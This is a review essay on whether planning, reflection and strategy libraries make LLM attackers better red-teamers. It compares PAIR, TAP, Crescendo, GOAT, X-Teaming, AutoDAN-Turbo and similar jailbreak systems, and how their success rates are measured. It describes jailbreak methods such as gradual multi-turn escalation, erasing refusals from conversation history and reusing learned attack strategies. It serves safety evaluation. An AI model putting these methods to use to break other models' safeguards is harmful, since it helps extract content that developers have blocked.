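# Do planning, reflection and strategy selection make language models better red-teamers?

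## What an LLM attacker does and how its success is measured

Red-teaming a large language model (LLM) means attacking it to find inputs that make it misbehave, so that its developer can fix the weaknesses before someone else exploits them. Most of the research studies two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its user or developer did not authorise. An indirect prompt injection is placed in material the model reads while working, such as a web page or an email. People used to do most of this testing by hand, but other language models now do much of it. Some of these models plan their attacks, work out why the target refused, and choose from a list of strategies. Whether these methods help depends partly on how the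 attackers work and partly on how researchers count their successes.

The argument for automating red-teaming is mostly about volume. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, argued that manual red-teaming cannot cover the range of unusual situations a widely used model will meet. *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's account of an attacker model it trained for internal use, adds that developers now train models against attacks as well as testing them, and that human exercises cannot supply enough varied examples for this training. OpenAI also reports that its latest models had already saturated the common robustness tests. When a model passes nearly all of these tests, a stronger attacker is needed to find its remaining failures.

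### The basic loop

An automated attack involves three roles. The attacker is the model that writes attacks, the target is the model under test, and the judge is the model or program that decides whether an attack worked. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) combined them in a method called PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which later work still uses as a baseline. Each run has a goal, which is one piece of harmful content that the target should refuse to produce. The attacker's instructions state the goal, suggest a general line of persuasion and give some examples. The attacker writes a prompt, the target answers, and the judge scores the answer. If the attack fails, the attacker uses the prompt, answer and score to write a new prompt. The run ends at the first success or after a set number of attempts.

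In PAIR, the attacker receives the whole history of the run, but the target receives each prompt without that history, so PAIR looks for one message that works by itself. It does this by repeatedly revising a prompt without an explicit plan or a store of strategies, which makes it a prompt-rewriting attacker. Chao and colleagues ran thirty parallel streams of three steps each, for at most 90 calls to the target per goal. They chose many short streams because most successes came at the first or second step. On 100 goals, PAIR succeeded on 88% with Vicuna-13B as the target, 48% with GPT-4 and none with Claude 2, though these results are now dated.

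With each new prompt, PAIR's attacker must also write an "improvement", which explains how the prompt is better than earlier attempts. Chao and colleagues included this step to get chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps on the way to its answer. Removing the step made PAIR slightly less successful. Because this simple baseline already includes some reflection, a paper that compares a "reflective" attacker with PAIR is comparing more reflection with less.

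Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, turned the same loop into a tree search, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning). Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker writes several variations of every prompt it is currently working on (four, in the main experiments).
2. An evaluator model deletes variations that have drifted away from the goal, before they cost a call to the target.
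3. The target answers the rest and the evaluator scores the answers. A success ends the run.
4. Otherwise the highest-scoring prompts, at most ten, go forward to the next round.

*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes this as beam search, a standard method that keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at each depth. PAIR is the special case with one variation per round and no pruning.

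Mehrotra and colleagues tested TAP on 50 goals with GPT-4-Turbo as the target, removing branching and the off-topic filter one at a time. The full method succeeded on 84% of goals with an average of 22.5 queries. Without branching, it succeeded on 48% with 33.1 queries, and without the filter, on 72% with 55.4 queries. Branching clearly raised the success rate, and the filter clearly reduced the number of queries. The filter's effect on success is less certain, since the 12-point difference is only six goals. PAIR succeeded on 44% in the same setting, with the same attacker model and evaluator. TAP nearly doubled that rate solely by searching more widely and discarding bad candidates sooner; its attacker did not reason any better about individual prompts.

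### Scaffolding, and two senses of "reasoning"

Scaffolding is the instructions and code around a model that make it plan, reflect, remember or choose among strategies. Planning means deciding on several moves before making the first. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing attacks carried out over multi-message conversations, distinguishes attackers that write all their messages in advance from those that write each message after reading the last reply. An attacker can also plan in advance and revise the plan during the conversation.

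Reflection means working out why an attempt failed and using that diagnosis in the next one. A low score from the judge is not enough to identify the cause. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026), which concerns attacks on models that use tools, points out that the same harmless final action can have different causes. The target may have rejected the attack at once, or a tool error may have interrupted an attack that was otherwise working. An attacker that sees only the final action cannot tell which happened and may fix the wrong thing.

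Strategy selection means choosing among named attack methods. The attacker can choose from a fixed list or from a strategy library, a stored set of methods that it retrieves from and may add to. The survey *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives AutoDAN-Turbo as an example of an attacker that discovers strategies over repeated interactions and retrieves them later.

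*Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker that combines planning, reflection and strategy selection. Before each message in a conversation, the attacker writes an observation about the target's last reply, a thought about progress towards the goal, and a strategy drawn from seven methods described in its instructions. It then writes the message, which is the only part the target receives. The attacker plans only one move at a time.

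Pavlova and colleagues rightly call this reasoning, but it comes from the attacker's instructions. A reasoning model is one whose developer trained it to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, gave such models a single set of instructions and left them to plan in a scratchpad hidden from the target. Transcripts of the two kinds of attacker can look much alike, but the difference matters in experiments. A researcher can delete a reflection step from GOAT's instructions and run it again, but cannot remove trained reasoning this way. If a new attacker has both a better scaffold and a reasoning model, researchers cannot tell from its score alone which of them produced the result.

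### Counting successes

The usual measure is attack success rate (ASR), the share of test goals on which at least one attempt succeeds, within a stated budget and under a stated judge. The goals mostly come from public benchmarks. AdvBench, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, contains 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmful strings for a target to reproduce. HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 text-only and 110 that come with an image.

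Not everyone computes the rate in the same way. The name suggests a share of attacks, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe, while most jailbreak papers report a share of goals. OpenAI's training results for GPT‑Red, on the other hand, do average over attempts. The two figures can be very far apart for the same attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

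1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 0.1, the chance of at least one success is 10% after one attempt, 65% after ten and 99.5% after fifty. This is best-of-N sampling, in which the attacker makes N independent attempts and keeps the best, without learning from one attempt to the next. ASR within *k* attempts, written ASR@k, therefore rises with *k* even for an attacker that never improves.

The formula assumes that every goal is equally hard. Suppose instead that *p* is 0.2 on half the goals and zero on the rest. The success rate after one attempt is still 10%, but after fifty it is about 50%, the most it can reach. Two attackers with the same single-attempt rate can therefore be almost fifty points apart after fifty attempts, and an attacker that leads after one attempt can trail after more. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a related effect in two Llama 2 models. Adding randomness to the target's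 sampling left the single-attempt rate near 20% across most settings but raised the best-of-49 rate, because more goals went from almost no chance of success to a small chance.

The same paper describes a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and its rival 31%, but the first kept the best of 392 responses per goal and the second had only one. With 392 responses, even a 1% chance of success on each gives a 98% chance of at least one success. The paper also reports a score of 83% from submitting unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat fifty times each. The strongest of seventeen jailbreak methods in an earlier study scored 88%, under a different judge. Some of the requests were so mild that answering them broke no policy, which inflates both numbers. Still, an elaborate attacker ought to beat the best-of-N baseline, which keeps the best of N responses.

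A query budget sets how many times the attacker may call the target for one goal. GOAT reached an ASR@10 of 88% against GPT-4-Turbo with ten attempts per goal, but each attempt was a conversation of up to five turns, so the attacker could get up to fifty replies. Attackers compared on success rate may also have used different numbers of queries. Against Claude 3 Opus, TAP succeeded on 60% of goals and PAIR on 24%, but TAP used 116 queries per goal and PAIR used 55. Zhang and colleagues fix the number of turns, retries, calls to the target and sampled strategies together, because an attacker limited on one can compensate with another.

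The measured success rate also depends on the judge. Chao and colleagues compared six candidate judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 100 prompts and responses. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of the failures as successes and missed 7% of the real successes. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, wrongly flagged 7% of the failures and missed 47% of the real successes. At those rates, an attack that really works on half its attempts would score about 55% under GPT-4 and 30% under Llama Guard. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard for PAIR's main results because they preferred to undercount successes.

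More attempts give the judge more chances to record a false success. If a 7% false-alarm rate applied independently to each attempt, an attack that never worked would register a success on about half the goals after ten attempts and on 97% after fifty. Real false alarms probably cluster on particular goals and styles of answer, so the inflation should be smaller, but it still grows with the number of attempts. The judge's scores often guide the attacker during the run as well, and the attacker can then learn to score highly without getting the harmful content. Mazeika and colleagues warned about this in 2024. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) addresses it by scoring every response after the run with a separate judge that had no part in the attack.

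### What "better" can mean

Papers most often claim a higher ASR, followed by fewer queries per success. Some claim transfer, meaning that an attack found on one target also works on others. A method with a higher ASR does not necessarily produce more attacks that transfer. TAP found far more jailbreaks than PAIR, but Mehrotra and colleagues report that a similar number from each method worked on new targets.

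ASR does not measure coverage, which is how many different weaknesses an attacker finds. A thousand successes might reveal one weakness or fifty, and the ASR would be the same. An attacker can score well by using one trick everywhere. PAIR had three lines of persuasion available against Vicuna, but role-playing alone was enough for 82 of the 88 goals it achieved. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, from the GPT-4 period, reports that automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new attacks that did not work. For a developer, the most valuable result may be a new failure mode, a weakness that explains many successful attacks and that one fix could address.

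*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) distinguishes an attacker's raw strength from its usefulness for certifying a model. An attacker that breaks acceptable and unsafe models equally often, say 90% of the time, provides no evidence about which kind it faced. If it instead breaks unsafe models 90% of the time and acceptable ones 10% of the time, even a single failed campaign provides a lot of evidence.

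Researchers disagree about what makes an LLM attacker strong. Some credit planning, because an attacker that steers a conversation and adapts to replies can elicit content that no single message would. Others credit accumulated strategies, which save the attacker from rediscovering what works for each new goal. A third view is that reflection helps, because an attacker improves when it learns why it failed rather than just that it failed. Hagendorff and colleagues think the planning built into reasoning models makes most scaffolding unnecessary, and Panfilov and colleagues find, more broadly, that more capable models make better attackers. For GPT‑Red, OpenAI relies on training, using reinforcement learning against defenders that improve alongside the attacker. Sceptics attribute a good part of the reported progress to larger search budgets and more lenient judges, and Zhang and colleagues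 supply much of the evidence for this.

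## The case for planning the conversation and adapting to replies

The argument for planning is that some targets refuse a request made all at once but answer it when a conversation builds up to it in small steps, and that each reply gives the attacker information it could not have had beforehand, such as which part of the request led to a refusal. The attacker can then change that part. Three designs use these ideas. Crescendo always escalates gradually, GOAT chooses a new move after every reply, and X-Teaming writes whole plans in advance and revises them during the conversation. The Crescendo and GOAT results date from 2024 and describe models that developers have since replaced.

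### Building up context

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, an attack that opens with a harmless general question about the subject. Later messages refer back to what the target has just written and ask for slightly more, so the conversation moves gradually towards the goal and the attacker rarely has to state it. Russinovich and colleagues compare this to the foot-in-the-door effect in psychology, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. They attribute the effect in language models to a tendency to continue existing patterns and give heavy weight to recent text, especially text the model wrote itself. The user's messages also contain little harmful wording for filters to detect.

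They tested this explanation on Llama 2 70B, whose output probabilities are public, by measuring how likely its answer was to open with a word that usually signals compliance. The goal was a mild one, to get the model to write a paragraph containing a particular swear word. The conversation consisted of a broad background question, a narrower one, and a request that referred back to the previous answer. After both questions, the request had a 99.9% chance of compliance. Without the broad question, the chance was 17.3%. When the request followed both questions but named the word outright, the chance fell below 1%. Compliance therefore depended as much on the indirect wording of the last message as on the build-up.

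In a further test, Russinovich and colleagues fed the model its own previous answer one sentence at a time. The chance of compliance rose as the answer grew, and it still reached 100% when they left out the most influential sentence, which suggests that the effect builds up across the context rather than coming from one sentence. These results cover one easy goal on one old model, and they measure the opening word of a reply rather than a finished answer. But unlike comparisons between whole attackers, the experiment varies the context while keeping the final request the same.

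Defended models show a similar pattern. Circuit breakers are a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. In earlier work, they cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-message attacks to 3.8% on average. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks on a circuit-breaker model were judged successful. The two figures come from different papers with different judges, and the LLM judge for the second did not always apply the paper's definition of success. Differences in judging alone probably do not explain such a large gap.

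Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, cite a starker contrast from 2024, in which three automated single-message methods never broke a defended model, while people attacking over several messages succeeded 70.4% of the time. The two kinds of attack differed both in the number of messages and in whether a program or a person wrote them.

### Reacting to replies

The automated version of Crescendo uses GPT-4 as the attacker. Its instructions describe the technique and give examples of successful conversations. Each round then runs as follows:

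1. The attacker reads the target's last reply, a list of its own earlier questions with summaries of the answers, and the judge's scores. It then writes the next question.
2. A refusal judge checks the reply. If the target refused, the program deletes the question from the conversation, so that the refusal does not influence later replies. The attacker keeps a record of it. The program can do this ten times.
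3. Otherwise a GPT-4 judge scores the reply, and a second GPT-4 judge reviews the first one's reasoning. Russinovich and colleagues added the second judge because the first sometimes acknowledged that the target had completed the task but would not declare a success.

The Crescendo evaluation ran ten conversations for each of 50 AdvBench goals. On GPT-4, an average of 56.2% of conversations succeeded, and the attack achieved 98% of goals at least once. On Gemini Pro, the figures were 82.6% and 100%. Crescendo's average success rate on GPT-4 was 16 to 34 percentage points higher than its rivals'. The abstract reports this lead as 29–61% because it divides the gap by Crescendo's own rate.

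One of those rivals, the Contextual Interaction Attack, also uses several messages but does not adapt, because it writes all of its preparatory questions before it contacts the target. With the same attacker model, goals, judge and number of runs, it averaged 35.6% on GPT-4 and 42.4% on Gemini Pro, which is 21 and 40 points below Crescendo. These gaps are consistent with a real benefit from reading replies, but adaptation may not explain all of the difference, because the two methods also have different instructions and only Crescendo can erase a refusal and try again.

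Russinovich and colleagues also took questions from successful conversations with other models and replayed them against GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, so the questions no longer responded to the target's replies. The replays worked on most tasks, but less well than conversations written for the target. They succeeded at least 90% of the time on one political misinformation task and almost always failed on two harder tasks. Some replayed questions referred to text that the new target had never written, so the test probably exaggerates the benefit of adapting.

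A third experiment varied how many refusals the program could erase from the conversation history. When it could erase none, GPT-4 still complied every time on the easiest task, but a hate-speech task became hard. Doubling the number of rounds made up for only part of the loss. The attacker could read every reply in all of these conditions, so the experiment tests the value of a clean history but doesn't show what happens when an attacker stops adapting.

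GOAT gives the attacker more freedom than Crescendo, which always escalates. GOAT's attacker can switch or combine its seven methods after any reply. Conversations last at most five turns, and Pavlova and colleagues run the judge only after they end. Until then, the attacker has to gauge its progress from its own written observations and thoughts.

GOAT's transcripts best illustrate the argument that refusals are informative. An outright refusal, a vague answer and an answer that complies but adds criticism all fall short of the goal, and each calls for a different next message. In one conversation, the target complied and then condemned what it had written. In its observation, the attacker identified the condemnation as the remaining problem, and it used a different method in its next message to address it.

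Pavlova and colleagues found that successful conversations with Llama 3.1 8B usually began with a fictional or hypothetical framing, while the methods used in the last turn were more evenly spread. This is consistent with the attacker adapting, but it does not prove that switching helps, because a conversation reaches a later turn only if the first method has not already worked.

They also found that success rose with the number of turns. Any unsafe reply counts as a success, so each message gives the attacker another attempt, and success would rise somewhat even if earlier turns contributed nothing. Separating the effect of earlier turns from that of extra attempts would require comparing one five-message conversation with five separate messages from the same attacker. None of the papers on the three designs reports that comparison, and Pavlova and colleagues do not test GOAT without its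 observations and thoughts.

Pavlova and colleagues compare GOAT with Crescendo, which they rebuilt with the same attacker model, judge and limit of five requests per conversation. GOAT did better on all five targets, both with one conversation per goal and with ten. But five requests is half of Crescendo's original limit, and Pavlova and colleagues note that gradual escalation needs more turns to reach its peak. Since both attackers adapt, the result is better evidence for the value of having several methods, or of working quickly, than for the value of adaptation.

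### Planning before the first message

Neither Crescendo nor GOAT writes out a whole conversation in advance. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, argue that an attack spread over many messages needs an overall plan as well as adjustment along the way, and that earlier attackers lacked the variety of human red-teamers. They divide the work among four components:

1. A planner writes 50 plans for each goal in five sets of ten, using earlier plans as context so that the new ones differ. A plan specifies a persona, a setting, a general approach and a path from neutral topics to the goal. The program tries ten of the plans, chosen at random.
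2. An attacker writes the message for the current stage of the plan, taking account of the conversation and scores so far.
3. A verifier scores the reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A 5 ends the conversation as a success. If the score has held steady or risen, the attacker moves to the next stage.
4. If the score has fallen, a prompt optimiser uses the verifier's explanation to rewrite the message, up to four times. Each attempt uses up one of the conversation's seven turns, and only the best exchange stays in the history.

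If the plan runs out before the turns do, the planner reads the conversation and adds further stages, keeping the same persona and setting.

The table gives the main settings and results for the three designs. The call limits follow from the number of conversations and turns.

| Design | Attacker model | Most calls to the target per goal | Judge | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo (2024) | GPT-4 | 100 (10 conversations of 10 rounds) | GPT-4, reviewed by a second GPT-4 judge | 50 AdvBench goals: GPT-4 98%, Gemini Pro 100% |
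| GOAT (2024) | A general model trained to help regardless of safety | 50 (10 conversations of 5 turns) | Llama 3 70B, after the conversation | 100 JailbreakBench goals: Llama 3.1 8B 97%, GPT-4-Turbo 88%, Llama 2 7B 85% |
| X-Teaming (2025) | Qwen2.5-32B, with GPT-4o as planner | 70 (10 plans of 7 turns), or 500 for Claude targets | GPT-4o, which also guides the attack | HarmBench test set: DeepSeek V3 98.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 96.2%, GPT-4o 94.3%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 87.4%, Llama 3 8B 85.5%, Llama 3 70B 84.9%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.9% |

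Ranking these designs would require tests under common conditions, but the goals, targets, judges and budgets behind these rates all differ. For example, Russinovich and colleagues reported that Crescendo succeeded on 91% of 100 HarmBench goals with GPT-4 as the target, while Rahman and colleagues list it at 46% on HarmBench with GPT-4o.

In the X-Teaming paper, Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on SafeMTData, a safety dataset of multi-message conversations that accompanies an earlier attacker called ActorAttack. ActorAttack then succeeded on only 21.4% of goals, but X-Teaming succeeded on 91.8%, slightly more than against the original model. Training against one style of conversation did not protect the model from an attacker that could plan other styles. X-Teaming's plans were also more varied than ActorAttack's, scoring 0.702 against 0.278 on a measure of how much their texts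 differ in meaning, although texts that differ greatly in meaning can still exploit the same weakness.

The planner's contribution is harder to establish, because Rahman and colleagues never test the system without it. They instead vary the number of plans, turns and optimiser attempts, using the fine-tuned Llama model as the target. Their percentages all match whole numbers out of 41 goals, so each goal accounts for about 2.4 percentage points.

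With seven turns and no optimiser, going from 10 plans to 40 raised the success rate from 70.7% to 97.6%. But 40 plans also allow 280 calls to the target instead of 70, and best-of-N sampling would have improved with that budget too. Increasing the turns from two to eight, with ten plans, also gave the attack more attempts, and raised the rate from 19.5% to 92.7%. The rate fell to 87.8% at ten turns.

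Of the ablations in the three papers, the optimiser experiment gives the most direct support for reacting to a bad reply. Adding one optimiser attempt raised the success rate from 70.7% to 92.7%, a gain of nine goals. Optimiser attempts count towards the turn limit, so the attacker was not allowed extra calls. However, GPT-4o both supplies the scores that guide the optimiser and decides whether the attack has worked, so part of the gain may come from fitting prompts to GPT-4o's judgements rather than from better attacks. The results also look noisy. Ten plans without the optimiser gave 70.7% at seven turns in one experiment and 92.7% at eight turns in another. One extra turn is unlikely to add nine goals, and if the difference is mostly chance, the optimiser's gain could be too.

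### Whether one message can do the same work

Ha and colleagues question whether the attacker needs several messages. They started with 537 conversations in which professional red-teamers had jailbroken a model. Their method, M2S (multi-turn to single-turn), copies the red-teamer's messages from a conversation into one prompt, using one of three fixed layouts. They sent both the original messages, one by one, and the single-prompt versions to the same four target models, and had the same judge score the answers.

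Their headline rates of 70.6% to 95.9% take the best of the three layouts for each conversation, which gives the single-prompt side three attempts against one. The rates for individual layouts make a fairer comparison:

| Target | Messages sent one by one | Individual layouts, lowest to highest | Best of three layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
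| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |

Individual layouts beat the conversation in six of the twelve comparisons and lost in the other six. On two further sets of conversations, they matched or beat it in 18 of 24 comparisons. Sending the messages separately therefore gave no consistent advantage for these attacks.

The conversations did better on stricter measures. They drew a larger share of answers with the highest harm score than the single prompts did in ten of the twelve comparisons on the main dataset. Llama Guard 3 classified 66.1% of the conversations as safe, compared with 57–59% of the single prompts, depending on the layout. Compressing a conversation into one prompt seems to preserve the attack's ability to get an answer better than its ability to get a complete answer or avoid detection.

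M2S uses recorded conversations, in which the attacker's messages stay the same whatever the new target replies, so it does not test an adaptive attacker. It compares sending the same content over several turns with sending it in one message, which is relevant to the argument from gradual context but hardly at all to the argument from adaptation. The red-teamers had also found their wording by talking to a model, so a conversation could still be the best way to discover an attack that later fits into one message.

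Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, found by contrast that attacks work better with more turns. Their benchmark contains 10,389 scripted attacks of two to six messages, covering 2,665 harmful requests. The scripts succeeded more often than single-message attacks on the same requests, and the gap widened as the number of turns increased. In the categories where single messages did worst, six-turn scripts raised success by as much as 44.8 points.

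This comparison uses the same requests for both kinds of attack, but a different fine-tuned model, ADV-LLM, wrote the single messages. Selection also favours the scripts, because Song and colleagues kept a script only if it succeeded in at least 75% of its trials across several models and judges, and they describe no such filter for the single messages. The scores also depend heavily on the judge. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the target, Llama Guard labelled 83% of the benchmark's attacks as successes, while GPT-4o-mini labelled 27% as successes.

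A smaller test in the same paper avoids the selection problem. Song and colleagues had their trained generators turn each of 50 new requests into longer attacks, without filtering for success. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate was 8% for the original single prompts, 20.8% for two to six turns and 14.8% for seven to ten. On Qwen3-8B, it rose from 8% to 14.8% and then 16.8%. On DeepSeek, it barely changed, from 14% to 16.8% and then 17.8%. Several turns helped on each target, but much less than in the main comparison, and going beyond six turns had no consistent effect. The single prompts still came from an existing dataset, while a trained attacker wrote the conversations, so part of the gain may come from better writing.

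Song and colleagues also ran X-Teaming on their requests with one attempt each, far below its normal budget. With GPT-4.1-mini as the target, it succeeded on 49.9% of them, while MultiBreak's scripts, which don't adapt to replies, succeeded on 71.0%. However, the scripts had already passed testing on other models, while X-Teaming started afresh on each request. Evidently, an attacker doesn't need to adapt to the current target if its messages were developed through enough trial and error on earlier ones.

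## The case for learning and choosing among named strategies

An attacker can also store the results of its own attempts and use them on later goals. PAIR, TAP and Crescendo start every goal with the same instructions and carry nothing over from earlier goals. If a target fails in similar ways on many goals, an attacker that reuses the methods that worked should need fewer attempts, and should reach some goals it would miss if it started fresh. It needs a set of strategies and a way to choose among them.

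### Where the strategies come from

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDAN-Turbo*, built a library from the attacker's own attempts, using models that developers have since replaced. They define a strategy as any added text that raises the score a judge gives the target's reply. The process has four steps:

1. The attacker works on a goal without any strategy, and the program logs each prompt, reply and score. This first phase covers 50 goals, with up to 150 attempts at each.
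2. The program picks two attempts from the log. If the second scored higher, a summariser model compares the two prompts and writes down what improved, as a name, a short definition and an example. It also sees the strategies already in the library, so that it does not record one twice.
3. The program files the strategy under an embedding of the target's reply to the weaker prompt. An embedding is a list of numbers representing a text's meaning, so similar replies have similar embeddings.
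4. During a later attack, the program embeds the target's latest reply and finds the stored replies closest to it. From the strategies filed under those, it retrieves the ones that had raised the score most.

The third step is useful because a change that got past one refusal may get past a similar refusal on another goal. If a retrieved strategy had raised the score by more than 5 points, the attacker must use it. If the best gains were between 2 and 5 points, the attacker may combine several strategies. Below that, it must avoid the retrieved strategies and invent something else. The first attempt at each goal uses no strategy, because there is no reply to compare yet.

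The second step is the weak point. Two prompts usually differ in several ways, so the summariser has to guess which difference mattered, and a wrong guess can still enter the library.

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gets its strategies from published research instead. A proposer agent searches an academic database for jailbreak papers from the past year and scores them for novelty and reported success. It then writes proposals, some of which combine ideas from several papers, and a second component turns the promising ones into code. If a new attack succeeds on less than 30% of a small validation set, the agent revises it. The system started with four human-designed attacks and added eight. Adding them took 82 model calls, while Zhou and colleagues count about 60,000 for AutoDAN-Turbo's learning phase. Much of the difference comes from reusing what other researchers had already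 discovered.

In *JailbreakSkill*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) also begin with published methods, distilling papers and code repositories into sixteen "skills". Each skill is a file that describes one way to rewrite a request and when to use it. The skills fall into three families: encoding or distorting the text, presenting the request as code or a table to complete, and placing it in a different context.

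### What the library adds

Liu and colleagues gave AutoDAN-Turbo, PAIR and TAP the same number of queries per goal. Against Llama 3 70B, the three methods had similar success rates after ten queries: 11.3%, 9.5% and 9.3%, respectively. After 25 queries, AutoDAN-Turbo had reached 46.0%, PAIR 21.5% and TAP 24.4%. After 125, AutoDAN-Turbo had reached 63.8%, while the other two had not improved.

One would expect that pattern if the library gets more useful as it grows. Oddly, though, PAIR and TAP gained nothing from a hundred extra queries. Liu and colleagues set the models' sampling temperature to zero, which removes the randomness from their output, so an attacker that restarts with the same instructions will tend to repeat itself. AutoDAN-Turbo's instructions change whenever it retrieves a different strategy. Some of its lead may therefore come from this source of variety, which the baselines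 lacked.

Once the library was complete, AutoDAN-Turbo needed an average of 6.7 queries per successful attack, compared with about 52 for PAIR and TAP. These averages exclude failed attacks and the calls used to build the library. Those 60,000 calls would add 250 per goal if the library were used only for the 240 HarmBench goals in Zhou and colleagues' evaluation. Building the library therefore makes sense only if it is useful elsewhere, and there is good evidence that it is. Liu and colleagues continued the learning on the same HarmBench goals they tested on, but the success rate fell by less than 4 points on requests from other datasets.

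Liu and colleagues also took a library of 21 strategies produced by attacks on Llama 2 7B and gave it, unchanged, to other attackers. Against Llama 3 70B, a Llama 2 7B attacker using this library succeeded on 41.3% of goals, and a Llama 3 70B attacker using the same library succeeded on 58.8%. When the Llama 3 70B attacker was allowed to add its own strategies, the library grew to 33 and the success rate rose to 60.5%. In this test, switching to the stronger attacker raised the success rate by 17.5 percentage points, about ten times the 1.7-point gain from adding twelve strategies.

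Adding seven strategies designed by people helped somewhat more. Across four pairings of attacker and target, the success rate rose by 4 to 8 points when Liu and colleagues added them late in the learning phase, and by 2 points or less when they added them at the start. The largest gain is doubtful, however, because it is measured from a rate of 73.8% for a Gemma attacker against GPT-4-Turbo, while the main results give 83.8% for the same pairing. If the higher figure is the right baseline, the added strategies made the attacker slightly worse.

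Zhou and colleagues removed parts of AutoRedTeamer's library and attacked Llama 3.1 70B again. The ASR was 0.82 with the full library (their text gives 0.86, but two tables give 0.82), 0.78 with only the attacks the agent had proposed, and 0.75 with only the human-made ones. On 240 goals, these drops amount to about ten and seventeen goals. Either half alone achieved most of the full library's ASR, so the two must succeed on many of the same goals. The agent's ability to build a competitive library without the human-made attacks is probably the more interesting result.

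Against this target, a single fixed attack did as well as AutoRedTeamer's case-by-case choices. Zhou and colleagues took the best attack combinations from the system's memory and ran each one on every goal. One combination, a human-written jailbreak with an encoding attack, scored 0.83. They picked it after seeing the results, which biases the comparison in its favor, and the system had to find it first.

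When there are many targets, however, a library of skills is useful, mainly because targets have different weaknesses. This also makes the choice of skill important. Wen and colleagues tried each of their sixteen skills once on every goal, against eight models. The skill with the best average succeeded 42.1% of the time, but on AdvBench it never worked against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Choosing the best skill for each target and benchmark with hindsight would cover 54.0% of goals, and all sixteen together covered 72.6%. The 72.6% figure allows sixteen attempts per goal and the 54.0% figure only one, so some of the gap would appear even if the attacker sampled one skill repeatedly. But on HarmBench, an average of 10.8 skills per target each solved at least one goal that no other skill did.

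### Choosing from a record of past results

In AutoRedTeamer, a language model with a three-part memory chooses each attack. The first part stores earlier test cases and the attacks used on them, and the program looks up the cases most similar to the current one. The second tracks statistics for each attack, including its success rate, cost and frequency of use. The third lists the attacks already applied to the current case. The model reads all this, picks an attack and writes a justification for its choice.

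Against GPT-4o, the full system had an attack success rate of 0.69, compared with 0.43 without memory-based selection and 0.12 with random selection. Zhou and colleagues conclude that choosing attacks requires a language model's prior knowledge and reasoning ability.

The memory result is large, but the other two conditions look weak. PAIR, one of the attacks in the library, scored 0.53 on GPT-4o by itself in the same paper, using 27 calls per goal. Always choosing PAIR might have beaten the language model without memory. Random selection may also actively hurt performance, because AutoRedTeamer can apply several attacks in sequence to the same prompt, and a random sequence could make the request unreadable.

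JailbreakSkill's first stage replaces this judgement with a formula. For each skill and category of harm, the program keeps the number of past attempts, *n*, and their average score from the judge, *z̄*. With *N* as the total number of attempts in that category, it ranks the skills by

*z̄* + *β*√(log *N* / *n*).

This is an upper confidence bound (UCB), a standard solution to the multi-armed bandit problem of choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs are unknown. The first term favours skills that have done well. The second is a bonus for skills with few attempts, whose quality is still uncertain. Wen and colleagues set *β*, which controls the size of the bonus, to 0.45.

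Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that the program has made 20 attempts in one category, using three skills. The numbers are invented:

| Skill | Attempts | Average score | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| B | 6 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| C | 2 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

The program tries C first, although C has the lowest average, because two attempts are weak evidence of how well it works. If C fails with a score of 0, its average drops to 0.27, its bonus to 0.45 and its total to 0.72. The program then tries A on the same goal, and C ranks last at the start of the next goal in the category. The program tries skills with no attempts in a category before all others. It uses each skill at most once per goal and stops at the first success.

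With at most ten calls per goal, Wen and colleagues report these averages over eight targets:

| Attacker | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 70.9% | 54.6% |
| JailbreakSkill, random order | 63.9% | 60.7% |
| JailbreakSkill, UCB order | 72.0% | 68.1% |

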